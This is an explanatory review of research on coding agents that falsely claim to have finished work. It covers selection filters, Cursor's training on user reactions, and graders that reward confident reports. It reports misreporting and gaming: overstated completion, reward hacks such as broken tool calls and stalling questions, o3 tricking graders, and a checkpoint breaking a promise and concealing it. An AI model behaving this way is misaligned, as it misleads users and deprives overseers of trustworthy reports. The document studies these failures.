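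The example also leaves out what Smyth and colleagues call omissions, which are reports that don't mention missing work. If a filter accepts omissions as readily as false claims, they too will increase at the expense of honest reports. An overclaim rate that counts only explicit claims would then miss part of the decline in honest reporting.

### Whether the overall rate rises or falls

The two assumptions correspond to different reasons for failure. If every task is alike and the agent has a 60% chance of success on each, its accepted sessions include successful attempts at the kind of task it sometimes fails. Copying those attempts can raise its success rate, which would produce the upper part of the table.

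Now suppose the agent always succeeds on 60% of tasks and never on the other 40%. Every session on an impossible task ends in either a false claim or an honest report of failure, so there are no successes to copy. The lower part of the table shows the results of applying the formula to each kind of task separately, as Štrupl and colleagues' version does for each situation. True success stays at 60%.

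Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, draw the same distinction for reinforcement learning with an unreliable grader. They analyse GRPO, a method that scores several answers to the same prompt against one another. They compare it to natural selection because types of answer with above-average scores become more common and the rest become rarer. In their analysis, wrong answers disappear if the grader passes right answers more often than wrong ones, and take over if it does the reverse. The grader's errors otherwise change only how fast this happens. But if the model being trained has no chance of producing a right answer at the start, training never creates one.

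In the example, the filter initially accepts 95% of successes and 34% of failures, so Rad and colleagues' theory would predict that failures decline on any task the agent can sometimes do. The theory puts all wrong answers in one class, whether the agent falsely reports "Done" or honestly reports "four remain", so it doesn't predict what happens to honesty.

Most real workloads probably contain tasks of both kinds and many in between. On a hard but possible task, the overall overclaim rate can rise and then fall. Take a task on which the agent truly succeeds 10% of the time, falsely claims success 36% of the time and admits failure 54% of the time. With the same pass rates, and each successor reproducing the mix of accepted sessions, the overclaim rate goes from 36% to 63%, then 65%, then 59%, so a developer who stopped after one or two rounds would see only the rise. At first, false successes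 mostly replace admissions of failure, which rarely pass. Once few admissions remain, true successes start to replace false ones because they pass more often.

### What the theory of curated retraining proves

The most general mathematical support comes from work on generative models that train repeatedly on selected samples of their own output. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) uses the image generator Midjourney as a motivating example. Midjourney offers a user four pictures, the user enlarges one, and the enlarged pictures end up in a dataset that someone may use to train the next model.

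In their mathematical version, a person looks at K outputs and picks one, choosing output x with probability proportional to e^r(x), where the reward r(x) measures how much people like x. The next model trains on the picks. As K grows, the new probability of x approaches its old probability times e^r(x), divided by the average of e^r. This is the selection formula with e^r in place of the pass rate.

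They prove that when a model is trained only on such picks, the average of e^r rises in every round as long as the outputs differ in reward. The increase is at least (K − 1)/K times the variance of e^r, divided by the maximum of e^r. They also prove that the model converges to producing only the highest-reward outputs that the starting model could already produce, in their original proportions.

For agent sessions, the reward stands for whatever makes the filter accept a session. The result then implies that the acceptance rate keeps rising, as in the last column of the table. Honesty and real success rise with it only if the filter favours them. If the agent sometimes succeeds at a task, and true successes have the highest pass rate, they eventually dominate. If it never succeeds, false successes have the highest pass rate of the possible outcomes, so they dominate instead. If the filter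 reads only the final message and passes true and false successes equally, both survive in their original ratio while honest failure reports vanish. With the example's starting shares, the final mix is 79% true and 21% false successes.

Ferbach and colleagues' experiments show that a filter can also amplify something it doesn't measure. They retrained an image generator on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten classes. In each round, the model produced 50,000 images, and a simulated user kept 2,500. When the reward was the probability that an image showed an aeroplane, the model ended up producing almost only aeroplanes. In another run, the reward was a classifier's confidence in its answer, whatever the class. The mix of classes still became steadily more uneven, because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. A success filter could likewise favour false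 claims, even with no rule about claims, if confident reports tend to pass.

The theorems about training only on selected outputs show that repeated curation moves a model toward whatever the curator selects for, assuming a fixed reward and a model that can match any distribution exactly. They don't include tasks, tools or evidence, and the experiments used toy data and images. None of this proves that coding agents will overclaim more, because the theorems and experiments don't establish that a real filter selects for false claims or that a language model learns to make them from accepted sessions.

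*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion for a filter that accepts or rejects each example, which is closer to the filters developers use. The proof covers linear regression, where the model estimates a set of numbers. Filtering helps at first because it removes noisy examples. Over many rounds, however, the estimate converges to the values the verifier treats as correct, including any errors in them. A more selective verifier changes the speed of convergence but not the final estimate. Early improvement on a benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a filter is safe to use over many rounds.

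### What could weaken or strengthen the effect

The two-round example assumes that each successor trains only on the accepted sessions and imitates them faithfully, and that the tasks and the filter stay the same. Real training departs from all of these assumptions, and only some of the departures reduce overclaiming.

A model may exaggerate the patterns in its training data instead of reproducing them at the same rate. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) studies models whose predictions become training data for later models, without a success filter. In one example, photographs show healthcare workers who could be either doctors or nurses, and twice as many are labelled as nurses. A model that samples its labels in proportion to the data keeps the two-to-one ratio, but one that always chooses the most likely label calls everyone a nurse, and the error carries over into the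 next dataset. By the same logic, if a coding agent learns an 82% chance of writing "Done" after failed work and always chooses the most likely ending, it would write "Done" every time.

Imitation could also work against amplification. In the example, 81% of accepted sessions are true successes, and in many of those the tool results support the claim. A model might learn from them to claim success when the evidence supports it, or it might learn to end every session with a claim of success. Only training experiments can show which lesson models learn, because the shares in the formula are the same either way.

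Taori and Hashimoto keep the inputs the same from round to round, reasoning that an image tagger is unlikely to change which photographs people take. That assumption is less plausible for coding agents. As they improve, users may give them longer and harder jobs, which would keep the share of failures high. The overall overclaim rate would then look more like the lower part of the table.

Other training data can limit the effect. As another illustration, suppose that the filter is the same, true success stays at 60%, and half of each successor's failure examples come from outside the accepted sessions. If 40% of those outside examples are false claims, as with the starting model, the overclaim rate among failures levels off at 67% instead of approaching 100%. If all the outside examples are honest, the rate levels off at about 42%, close to the starting 40%.

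Ferbach and colleagues prove a similar limit for models that train on a mixture of curated outputs and fixed reference data, such as human work or the original model's outputs. The model stays within a set distance of the reference data if the curated share is below 1/K, which is a quarter when there are four pictures to choose from. The average reward still rises above its starting level. But *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found that a limited amount of real data did not protect an image model when some of the curation was deliberately misleading. An ordinary success filter could make the same mistake just as consistently, even though nobody intends it to mislead. How much protection developers get in practice depends on the share of accepted sessions in their training data, which is undisclosed.

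The pass rates are unlikely to stay the same either. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on automatic verifiers, cites a verifier that worked without reference answers and rejected 68% of wrong outputs from a weaker model but only 17% from a stronger one. The overall rejection rate can fall somewhat even if the filter's pass rate for each type of session stays the same. In the two-round example, the filter rejects 66% of the starting model's failures but only 32% of the second successor's, because almost all of the latter include a claim of success. If better models also produce failures that are harder to spot, a_f itself rises, and amplification speeds up.

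The same verifier wrongly rejected 49% of correct answers in the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% in the easiest quarter. An equally unreliable success filter would accept only about half of true successes on hard tasks. If it still accepted 70% of false claims of success, those claims would have the highest pass rate and would eventually replace true successes, even on tasks the agent could do.

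People's judgements can also change in response to the model, as *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) assumes in extending Ferbach and colleagues' theory. Users who come to trust an agent may check less of its work, which raises the pass rate for false claims. If they instead find enough broken work behind confident reports, they may check more and complain more often. If that brought a_f below a_h, false claims would become rarer among failures with every round, according to the same formula.

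## The case that users expose false claims

How much a success filter amplifies false claims depends on who checks the work. Users have an advantage over an automatic grader because they need the software to work and will sooner or later run it. If the developer in the twelve-callers example finds a broken caller and complains, training can treat "Done, all tests pass" as a mistake to avoid.

Engineers at Cursor argue for this view from their experience of training Composer, the company's own coding model, on users' reactions. Writing in March 2026, Jackson and colleagues treat reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what its developers wanted, as a serious risk. A model trained on a live product can exploit any flaw in how the company collects data, turns it into a signal or calculates the reward. But they think cheating is harder to get away with there than in a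 simulator, where it raises the model's score and nothing outside the benchmark reveals it. Real users, they say, are "less forgiving", so every attempted exploit amounts to a bug report the company can use to fix its training system. They add that if the reward truly captures what users want, a model that scores higher is better by definition.

The argument depends on that condition, which holds for false claims of success only if users react differently to a false "Done" than to a true one, and do so before Cursor calculates the reward.

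### How Cursor trains on its users

Composer still learns mostly in simulated coding environments. Jackson and colleagues find the computer fairly easy to simulate and the person much harder, and a model that plays the user brings in errors of its own. Training on live sessions, which they call real-time RL, avoids the problem by using real people. Each cycle has five steps:

1. Cursor serves the current checkpoint (a saved version of the model) to users, and software in the editor records how they respond.
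2. Cursor collects billions of tokens from these interactions and converts the responses into rewards.
3. The training system calculates from the rewards how to adjust all of the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour.
4. Cursor runs the new checkpoint through its test suites, including its own CursorBench, to look for significant regressions.
5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the checkpoint, and the next cycle starts from its sessions.

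The whole cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several checkpoints a day. The speed keeps the training data "on-policy", which means that the sessions come from the model being trained or one almost identical to it. Jackson and colleagues say that the signal is noisy even with on-policy data and needs large batches. With older data, they expect a greater risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

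Cursor tested the result on Composer 1.5 with A/B tests, which compare outcomes between users given different versions. The agent's edits persisted in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and response times fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error and don't say whether the percentages are relative.

None of these numbers measures whether the agent's reports were true. In the twelve-callers session, the eight sound edits would persist whether the agent's report was true or false, and the false report could score better on the follow-up measure. Fewer dissatisfied replies could mean that the agent did better work, or that it gave users less reason to check the work. The regression tests might catch a drop in honesty, but Jackson and colleagues don't mention any test that compares the agent's final report with its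 work.

Persistence is also an imperfect measure of code quality. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions, along with the code eventually committed, from open-source developers who agreed to publish their logs. When the agent wrote practically all the committed code, 65.0% of the lines it produced survived into the commit, compared with 55.9% when developer and agent wrote the code together. Yet the agent-written commits introduced about 3.2 times as many security vulnerabilities per line as the jointly written ones, as counted by an automatic code scanner. The two groups may involve different kinds of work, so the comparison doesn't show that less checking caused the vulnerabilities. But it does show that users can keep more of an agent's code when the code is less safe, and Baumann and colleagues say the higher survival rate may reflect less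 scrutiny.

### Two exploits in Cursor's training

Jackson and colleagues describe two exploits that Composer learned during this training. In the first, Composer learned to make a broken tool call on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor originally discarded examples with broken calls, so they could never receive a negative reward. Training made ordinary failed attempts less likely, so broken calls became relatively more likely. Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls in the data as negative examples.

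In the second exploit, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor does want Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but because of a quirk in the reward, asking never became worse than editing. Without a fix, the rate of edits would have fallen steeply. Cursor noticed the change through its monitoring and adjusted the reward.

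Both cases offer some support for the view. Composer found a flaw in the training system that changed its behaviour in the product, and the company traced and repaired the flaw. With a new checkpoint every few hours, a repair can also take effect quickly.

But the two cases are weak evidence that users expose false claims. Jackson and colleagues don't credit a user complaint in either case. Cursor's monitoring caught the unnecessary questions, and the paper doesn't say who or what revealed the broken calls. Both exploits also developed while real users were supplying the feedback, so the users' reactions didn't prevent them. Cursor can describe only the exploits it found, and both of these changed something that a company can easily count, malformed tool calls in one case and edits in the other. If Composer began to write "Done" after eight of twelve updates, its tool calls and edits would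 look the same as before.

The second exploit is relevant to false claims because the reward changed what Composer said to users as well as what it did to their code. Composer avoided a penalty for a bad edit by asking a question, and it could similarly avoid a penalty for an incomplete edit by reporting on it confidently.

An earlier result from Cursor also shows how a model can improve its metrics by doing less. Cursor had first used the technique on Tab, its autocomplete model, and announced in September 2025 that the new version made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and rejected far fewer. That is a real improvement for autocomplete, but an agent that is supposed to finish a job could achieve a similar gain by attempting less.

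### How often users object

Baumann and colleagues found that users of coding agents corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure in 45.7% of turns, and interrupted it in another 4.5%. Most of this feedback is ordinary steering, and an LLM judge still gave 87.5% of the sessions at least 50 out of 100 for success.

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* counts objections specifically to false reports. Its 20,574 sessions come from logs that developers published on GitHub, and they include an earlier release of SWE-chat. GPT-5.4 searched each session for episodes in which the agent departed from what the developer had asked for or meant, and the developer objected. A second pass removed almost half of the candidates because the conversation didn't support them, leaving 16,118 episodes. Two experts reviewed 200 of these and judged 93% genuine.

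Inaccurate self-reporting, mainly premature claims of success, completion or readiness, appears in 22.58% of the episodes, or about 3,640. In one, a developer asked the agent to confirm, item by item, that a task was complete and the feature worked. The agent reported that all ten items were in place. The developer then tried to add an IP address and got a database error, because a column the feature needed didn't exist.

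This fits the view that users expose false claims by running the program, finding the fault and reporting it. Users also prompted most of the visible corrections. Only 9.33% of all episodes had a resolution visible in the conversation. In 91.49% of those, the agent fixed the problem after the developer pushed back, and in 2.99% it corrected itself. The method partly explains this gap, because an episode counts only if a developer objects, which excludes any mistake the agent fixed before anyone noticed.

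The trend supports this view less well. Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of episodes per user message fell, but inaccurate self-reporting made up a growing share of them. If training on users' reactions were reducing false reports faster than other faults, that share should have fallen.

But the share can rise even if false reports become less common. If complaints fall from 100 to 60 while complaints about false reports fall from 20 to 15, the share rises from 20% to 25%. The mix of agents also changed. Command-line sessions are concentrated in the later months, and false reports make up 26.66% of episodes with command-line agents, compared with 20.36% in code editors. Within each group, the share still rose, but the increase wasn't statistically significant. Developers may also have become better at spotting false reports. Nobody outside the companies knows which of these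 models, if any, had trained on users' objections.

### What users catch, and what it costs them

Yang and colleagues examined false reports that users had challenged. They started with the SWE-chat objections in the earlier study and kept those in which the agent then admitted or corrected the mistake. They could compare 339 of the disputed claims with the agent's own records, and sorted these into four overlapping categories.

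| Category | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 69.3% | An agent switching a page to dropdown menus reported "All changes are in place", but some of the page's controls were still text boxes |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | After adding four to-do files to the existing six, an agent reported 14 |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | An agent blamed missing sound on one component without a test that isolated it |
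| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | An agent reported a fix "deployed and healthy" when the health check concerned the previous version |

The largest category is what this reference calls premature success claims. Yang and colleagues divide it into three kinds. In 110 claims, the agent said something was complete when a required part was missing. In 71, it promised behaviour under conditions that the code didn't handle. In the other 56, it treated a smaller result as proof of a larger one. For example, one agent tested a plugin's start-up with a stand-in for the real program and saw it finish in 19 milliseconds. The agent told the user that the plugin should start normally, but it hung when the user tried it.

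This collection includes only claims that users challenged, so its categories describe the false claims that users notice. Users can see at once that a plugin hangs, but a security review that skipped half the files may look fine for months and is much less likely to appear here.

After a user challenged a false claim, dealing with the problem took an average of 4.3 more user turns (median 3) and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time (median 5.6). An LLM labelled 40.3% of users' messages in these exchanges as dissatisfied, compared with 17.9% of messages from other sessions. These exchanges are useful to a developer who trains on users' reactions because they provide several messages about one false claim, often including a concrete failure.

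A filter that looked only for unhappy users would still miss some objections. Yang and colleagues' totals imply that 139 of the 188 first challenges, about 74%, were labelled dissatisfied. The others can be as mild as the question that exposed the miscounted to-do files: "wait, how did we suddenly go from 6 pending to 14?" A filter has to recognise that question as a challenge to the agent's report, even though the user doesn't sound annoyed.

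### Comparing objections with false reports

Estimating how many false reports go unchallenged also requires checking sessions where nobody complained. Yang and colleagues did this with a separate random sample of 500 SWE-chat sessions. They took one report from each session where they could, and kept 435 that described work on a task. One researcher compared the claims in each report with the preceding conversation and tool results, and a second verified the labels. A claim counted as unfaithful only if the records contradicted it or it went identifiably beyond them, so a missing test alone wasn't enough.

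They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports, or 37.24%, and more than one in 100 of those.

The earlier study found about 3,640 episodes of inaccurate self-reporting in 20,574 sessions, so users exposed a false report in at most 17.7% of sessions, and in fewer if some sessions contain several episodes. SWE-chat alone gives a similar ceiling of 21.1%, based on the 1,221 episodes Yang and colleagues began with, which appear to be the ones from the 5,785 SWE-chat sessions in that study. A rough comparison of either figure with 37% suggests that users object to about half of false reports at best.

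The two sides of this comparison don't match well, and the mismatches pull in different directions:

- Yang and colleagues checked one report per session. A session with several reports has more chances to include a false one, so the share of sessions with a false report is probably above 37%, and users would then be catching less than half.
- Their 37% includes wrong counts and unsupported technical explanations, which a user may see and not bother to mention. Users might do better on false claims of completion alone.
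- Some objections concern claims that turned out to be wrong although nothing in the agent's records contradicted them. Yang and colleagues would not label such a claim unfaithful.
- Developers who notice a false report and quietly fix the code don't appear among the objections at all. More users notice false reports than complain about them.

The samples are also narrow, because they come from people who chose to publish their sessions, many of them early adopters. Yang and colleagues caution that their 37.24% rate of unfaithful reports is not an estimate for SWE-chat as a whole. Measuring how often users expose false claims would require a single set of reports that had been checked for accuracy, along with a record of what each user did next. The 435 reports could serve this purpose, but Yang and colleagues don't say how many of the 162 unfaithful ones users challenged.

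Users might still protect the training data well enough if they let small errors pass but caught the serious ones, which are much rarer. When researchers ran an LLM judge over 8,600 real sessions, some from SWE-chat and some from their own agents, it flagged severe overselling in 1.8%, or roughly 155 sessions. A misleading claim counted as severe if it was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as covering up an untested change that went live. In one flagrant case, a tool for questioning the user returned sixteen empty answers, and the agent wrote a list of product decisions the user had supposedly made. The user noticed and asked why nobody had asked them any questions. But the judge counted misleading claims whether or not the user later exposed them, so the 1.8% doesn't show how many serious cases users catch.

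### What a user's silence can mean

A developer who trains on user reactions has to decide what to do with sessions that end without a reaction. In *Continually improving our agent harness*, Heule and Katz describe how Cursor judges changes to the software around its models. One measure, the "Keep Rate", is the fraction of the agent's code changes that are still in the codebase after fixed periods. For the other, a language model reads the user's reply to the agent's first output. They treat a pasted error message as a sign that the agent failed, and moving on to the next feature as "a strong signal the agent did its job".

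Treating a user's moving on without complaint as a sign of success is probably right on average, because most sessions go reasonably well. But a signal can be right most of the time and still miss most false claims. Suppose an agent reports success in 100 sessions, 80 of them truthfully, and users move on without complaint after 90% of the true successes and 58% of the false ones. Users then move on in about 84 sessions, of which 72 are true successes and 12 are false. Moving on correctly indicates success about 86% of the time, yet more than half of the false claims pass as approved.

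*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) gives a simple model of why missing feedback is hard to read. It uses the example of a user who copies a chatbot's answer. A copy occurs only if the user likes the answer and also acts on it:

observed copy = (user likes the answer) × (user acts).

If either factor is zero, the user doesn't copy the answer, so an uncopied answer may be bad or may have pleased someone who had no reason to copy it. A complaint about a false claim depends on more conditions. The user must notice the problem, do so before the developer collects the session, and tell the agent. If users notice 60% of false claims in time and mention 70% of those, they report 42% of false claims to the agent. The other 58% look like successes, which is the figure used in the illustration.

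Late discovery is a particular problem for fast training. Jackson and colleagues say that Composer usually receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. By the time the old caller crashes in the twelve-callers example, Cursor could have trained nine more checkpoints. A measure like the Keep Rate covers a longer period, but it tracks only the code that the agent wrote, so it would count the eight good edits as kept and miss the four that the agent never made.

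Longer tasks could help users expose false claims. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work in the background for hours between conversations with the user, which would make feedback less frequent but "crisper", because the user would judge a finished result. This depends on the user examining the result, and if the job is too big to examine, the user may read only the agent's report.

Silence can also mean that the user gave up. Abandoned sessions are hard to study in SWE-chat because it links sessions to committed code, and a developer who abandons the agent's work may never commit anything. The average success rating in the data is 73.2 out of 100. Baumann and colleagues calculated that if missing abandoned sessions made up 10% of all sessions and scored zero, the true average would be 65.9, and at 30% it would be 51.2. A company that records every session also has the abandoned ones,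 but they may look the same in its logs as sessions that ended with a satisfied user.

Honest reports of failure tend to draw a request for the remaining work, which a filter may classify as dissatisfaction. Suppose users object to 42% of false claims and ask for the rest of the work after 70% of honest failure reports. A filter that accepts only sessions with neither response would accept 58% of the false claims and 30% of the honest reports, and by the selection formula the ratio of false to honest reports would almost double with each round. If the filter accepted all the honest reports, the ratio would instead fall by 42% each round. Whether users' reactions make an agent more honest therefore depends partly on how the developer interprets requests for the remaining work.

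### Training on what users write next

Several research groups have tried training models directly on what users say, which avoids counting silence as approval. The results are encouraging for chat but provide little evidence about false reports by agents. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) trained models on a fixed set of real conversations, using people's natural feedback and their earlier chats, and reported gains on reasoning and other tasks. It mentions continually training a deployed model on its own conversations, as Cursor does, only as a promising next step.

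Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) were less optimistic in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*. They looked for implicit feedback in two large collections of chat logs and tested whether a model learns more from the content of a complaint than from the fact that the user complained. The content helped on short, human-written benchmark questions, but not on longer, more complex ones. Agent sessions are longer still, and a complaint may refer to something the agent did many steps earlier.

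*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) treats a change of subject very differently from Cursor. When a user asked for an email to a teammate and then asked for 27 times 4, the second message gave the model almost no training signal about the email. Under this method, an unrelated request after an unchallenged false "Done" would do little to reinforce or discourage the claim, whereas a filter that counts moving on as success would reinforce it.

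*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the most complete system of this kind for agents. After each of the agent's turns, a separate judge model reads the user message or tool output that follows and scores the turn +1, −1 or 0 several times. The majority vote becomes the reward. If the user's message contains a correction, such as "you should have checked the file first", the judge also turns it into a short hint. The system then compares how probable each word in the agent's turn is with and without the hint, and adjusts the agent's model accordingly. A correction can therefore target the sentence that was wrong, which a single reward for the whole session can't do.

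The system interprets a repeated request as dissatisfaction and a passing test as success. A judge that applied these rules crudely could also penalise honest reports and approve unfinished work because a narrow test passed. The experiments with personal agents used simulated users with set preferences, and the agent adapted to them within about ten sessions. These experiments can show that the system learns from complaints, but not how often real people would notice a false claim and complain.

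The system also misses false claims that get no reply, as would any method based on replies. It infers how the user reacted to a message from the next message in the session. An agent usually claims success in its last message, and a user who believes the claim may close the session without replying.

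## The case that false claims come from training rewards rather than recycled sessions

On the third view, models learn to overclaim during reinforcement learning, on tasks whose graders reward work that looks finished. A grader is whatever scores the model's attempts, such as a set of tests or another language model. If it scores a half-finished job higher with a confident report than with an honest one, training directly strengthens the confident report. Fine-tuning on accepted sessions could pass the habit on to a later model, but it wouldn't be the source. On this view, it therefore matters little which past sessions a developer feeds back into training, whereas it does matter on both the amplification view and the view that users expose false claims.

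### Greenblatt's account of Opus 4.5 and 4.6

Ryan Greenblatt argues for this view in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026). His evidence is mostly his own experience with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, along with other people's impressions, and he gives no systematic counts. He often has the models work alone for long periods on very hard tasks whose results are difficult to check. He warns that this probably makes the problems more common, or easier to see, than in ordinary use.

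In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which can do other work while it waits, and to make it interruptible. The agent wrote asynchronous versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones. It didn't make the program interruptible or test anything, and the existing tests passed because they still ran the old code. In its report, the agent called this an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had actually done the conversion, it said it hadn't. Another time, a set-up script for new machines printed errors, and the agent just reported that the task was done.

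Greenblatt tried to prevent early stopping by letting the agent exit only after it declared, in a set sentence, that it had completed the task and gone through a checklist. The agent sometimes wrote the sentence when it was false. Opus 4.6 left tasks badly incomplete much less often, which he attributes mostly to its larger context window. He also saw more cheating from Opus 4.6, but he had started giving it tasks that invite cheating.

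He calls the pattern "apparent-success-seeking", meaning that the model tries to appear to have done well across many kinds of task, possibly at the expense of other goals. He suspects the pattern is a jumble of habits that scored well in training, and doesn't think the models are sabotaging work or pursuing one coherent goal. He mainly blames how developers grade hard-to-check tasks in reinforcement learning. The agents tended to skip the parts of a job that were difficult and hard to check by program. He tentatively guesses that training rewarded them for skipping parts where a failure would have been obvious, and for not mentioning that they had skipped them.

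That pattern is weak evidence about the cause, because any agent is more likely to fall short on the difficult parts, however it was trained. Greenblatt says that in many of his examples he can't tell how much of the problem is lack of ability. The agents' ready admissions when asked are stronger evidence, because they suggest that the agents often had the information they needed to report honestly.

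In *Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents*, Fu describes similar behaviour that he saw while training and evaluating coding agents. The agents reasoned about which tests an evaluator would probably run, wrote a couple of easy tests, and declared the task done when those passed. They didn't tamper with tests or exploit a loophole. Fu says the cause is still unclear, and that better fine-tuning examples can reduce the behaviour considerably.

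Greenblatt sees about a 70% chance that by April 2027 the behaviour will be greatly reduced, or at least no longer be one of the main obstacles to using the models. He sees about a 45% chance that it will be virtually eliminated. Both forecasts are for work like his, with tasks as hard for future models as his are for current ones. He is more confident that agents will stop quitting early than that they will stop overselling their work. He thinks similar behaviour will very likely persist on tasks where even experts disagree about the result.

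### Why a grader might reward a false claim

The theory by Lang and colleagues, in which an agent learns to hide installation errors from the person judging it, explains how an evaluator with no wish to reward deception can do so. Let G(s) be the true value of a session s, and O(s) the part of it that the evaluator sees. She considers various sessions s′ that could have produced what she sees, and gives each a probability B(s′ | O(s)). Her rating is the average value of those possible sessions:

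G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) × G(s′).

Training then raises G_obs instead of G. The amount by which she overestimates a session is G_obs(s) − G(s), when that is positive.

Suppose that updating all twelve callers is worth 1, updating eight is worth 0.4, and the evaluator reads only the final message. If she thinks a report of "Done" is true 80% of the time, she rates it 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.88. She rates the honest "four remain" at 0.4. An agent that has updated eight callers therefore more than doubles its score by writing "Done", and gains nothing further by updating the other four. (This extends the theory to agents' own messages.)

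If the evaluator knew exactly how the agent behaves and reasoned perfectly, her ratings would be right on average, and the incentive would disappear. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic. They also tested a training method that accounts for what the evaluator can't see. In four simulated settings, ordinary training never found the best behaviour, while their method found it in three, once by luck. In the fourth, the agent still hid installation errors. A successful installation looks the same to the evaluator whether or not the agent has suppressed error messages, so training on her ratings can't determine which she would prefer. In some cases like this, the only remedy is to show the evaluator more of the work.

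An early experiment with human evaluators found the effect in practice. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a small coding model with a reward for passing the two simplest tests of each problem. They chose this reward to imitate people, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study. Ten students then judged programs the model wrote before and after the training, with ten minutes for each program and the option to run their own tests.

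After the model was trained, the students approved its programs 14.3 percentage points more often, although the programs were barely more likely to be correct. The students' error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. On problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, they accepted the wrong program 18.3 points more often. The trained model wrote less readable code and made fewer of the mistakes that people usually look for.

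A second model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers. After it was trained on a reward that imitated human judgements, people accepted 65.1% of its wrong answers, up from 41.0%. It had learned to defend them with selective or invented evidence.

Wen and colleagues prepared both models on existing solutions and arguments rather than recycled user sessions, so rewards alone were enough to make wrong work more convincing. However, the models were much smaller than today's agents, and the coding model did not report on the programs it wrote. The question-answering model came closer to falsely claiming success, because it misrepresented the evidence it was given.

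### OpenAI's explanation of o3's false claims

In August 2025, OpenAI gave a similar explanation for o3's false claims about its own actions, including claims that it had completed tasks when it hadn't. OpenAI wrote that some deception may come from the text models first learn from. It added that models can also learn during reinforcement learning to "trick" fallible graders, even when their reasoning shows uncertainty, because a successful trick earns a high reward.

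OpenAI's remedy, which rewarded o3's successor gpt-5-thinking for admitting failure on impossible tasks, covered several kinds of obstacle. Some coding tasks lacked network access or necessary hardware, or were too large to finish. In others, tools returned errors, or the request referred to an image that wasn't there. OpenAI then measured how often each model's responses were deceptive:

| Test | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
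|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks with an obstacle | 47% | 17% |
| Web research with broken tools | 61% | 11% |
| Questions about a missing image | 87% | 9% |

The improvement also appeared outside these tests. OpenAI checked conversations representative of real use with a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning. The monitor flagged about 4.8% of o3's responses as deceptive and about 2.1% of gpt-5-thinking's. These figures cover several kinds of deception, some of them minor.

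The results are consistent with rewards causing false claims, but they don't establish it. Rewarding admissions could reduce false claims even if the model had learned to make them by imitation, and the two models differ in more than this training. The three tests in the table also closely resemble the situations in which OpenAI trained the new model to be honest. On AbstentionBench, a benchmark from other researchers that includes unanswerable questions, the model's score for recognising when not to answer rose only from 0.44 to 0.53. That score measures something different, but the smaller gain suggests that the training may not carry over fully to new situations. The false claims that Smyth and colleagues recorded from the later GPT-5.6 models suggest the same.

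OpenAI has also tried rewarding honesty separately from task performance. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* describes an experiment with GPT-5 Thinking in which some training steps scored the model's answer as usual. In others, the model answered and then wrote a "confession" listing the answer's requirements and how well it had met them, and a reward model scored the confession. If an agent can earn a reward for accurately confessing to poor work, it has less reason to hide that work in the confession.

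### How honesty changed during o3's training

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of reinforcement learning by comparing checkpoints from a single training run of o3. The run trained the model for capabilities and included no safety training.

Højmark and colleagues call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. This is hard to measure from ordinary behaviour, because if the grader rewards honesty, a model that would be honest anyway and one that is honest only for the reward will act the same. The researchers therefore changed the models' beliefs about what the grader rewards.

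The researchers fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint on invented documents, such as articles and memos. One copy learned that OpenAI's grader rewards completing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other copy learned the reverse. The documents described these preferences but never showed a model acting on them, so they gave neither copy an example of dishonesty to imitate.

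In the main test, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but it can complete its coding task only by breaking that promise. Each condition had about 300 attempts.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
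| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In one transcript from a late checkpoint, which the researchers picked as an illustration, the model recalled that leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure, then reasoned that graders usually check whether tests pass. It promised never to use the tool, used it, and didn't tell the user. A second test, where the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying regulatory reports, also showed a small difference early in training and a large one late.

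Before the late checkpoint was given any of these documents, it already broke its promise about 87% of the time. Documents describing a grader that rewards completion therefore changed this rate little, while documents describing one that rewards honesty changed it a great deal. This is the expected result if the checkpoint already acted as if completion earned more reward. Højmark and colleagues suggest that both sets of documents may also reduce promise-breaking simply by drawing attention to honesty.

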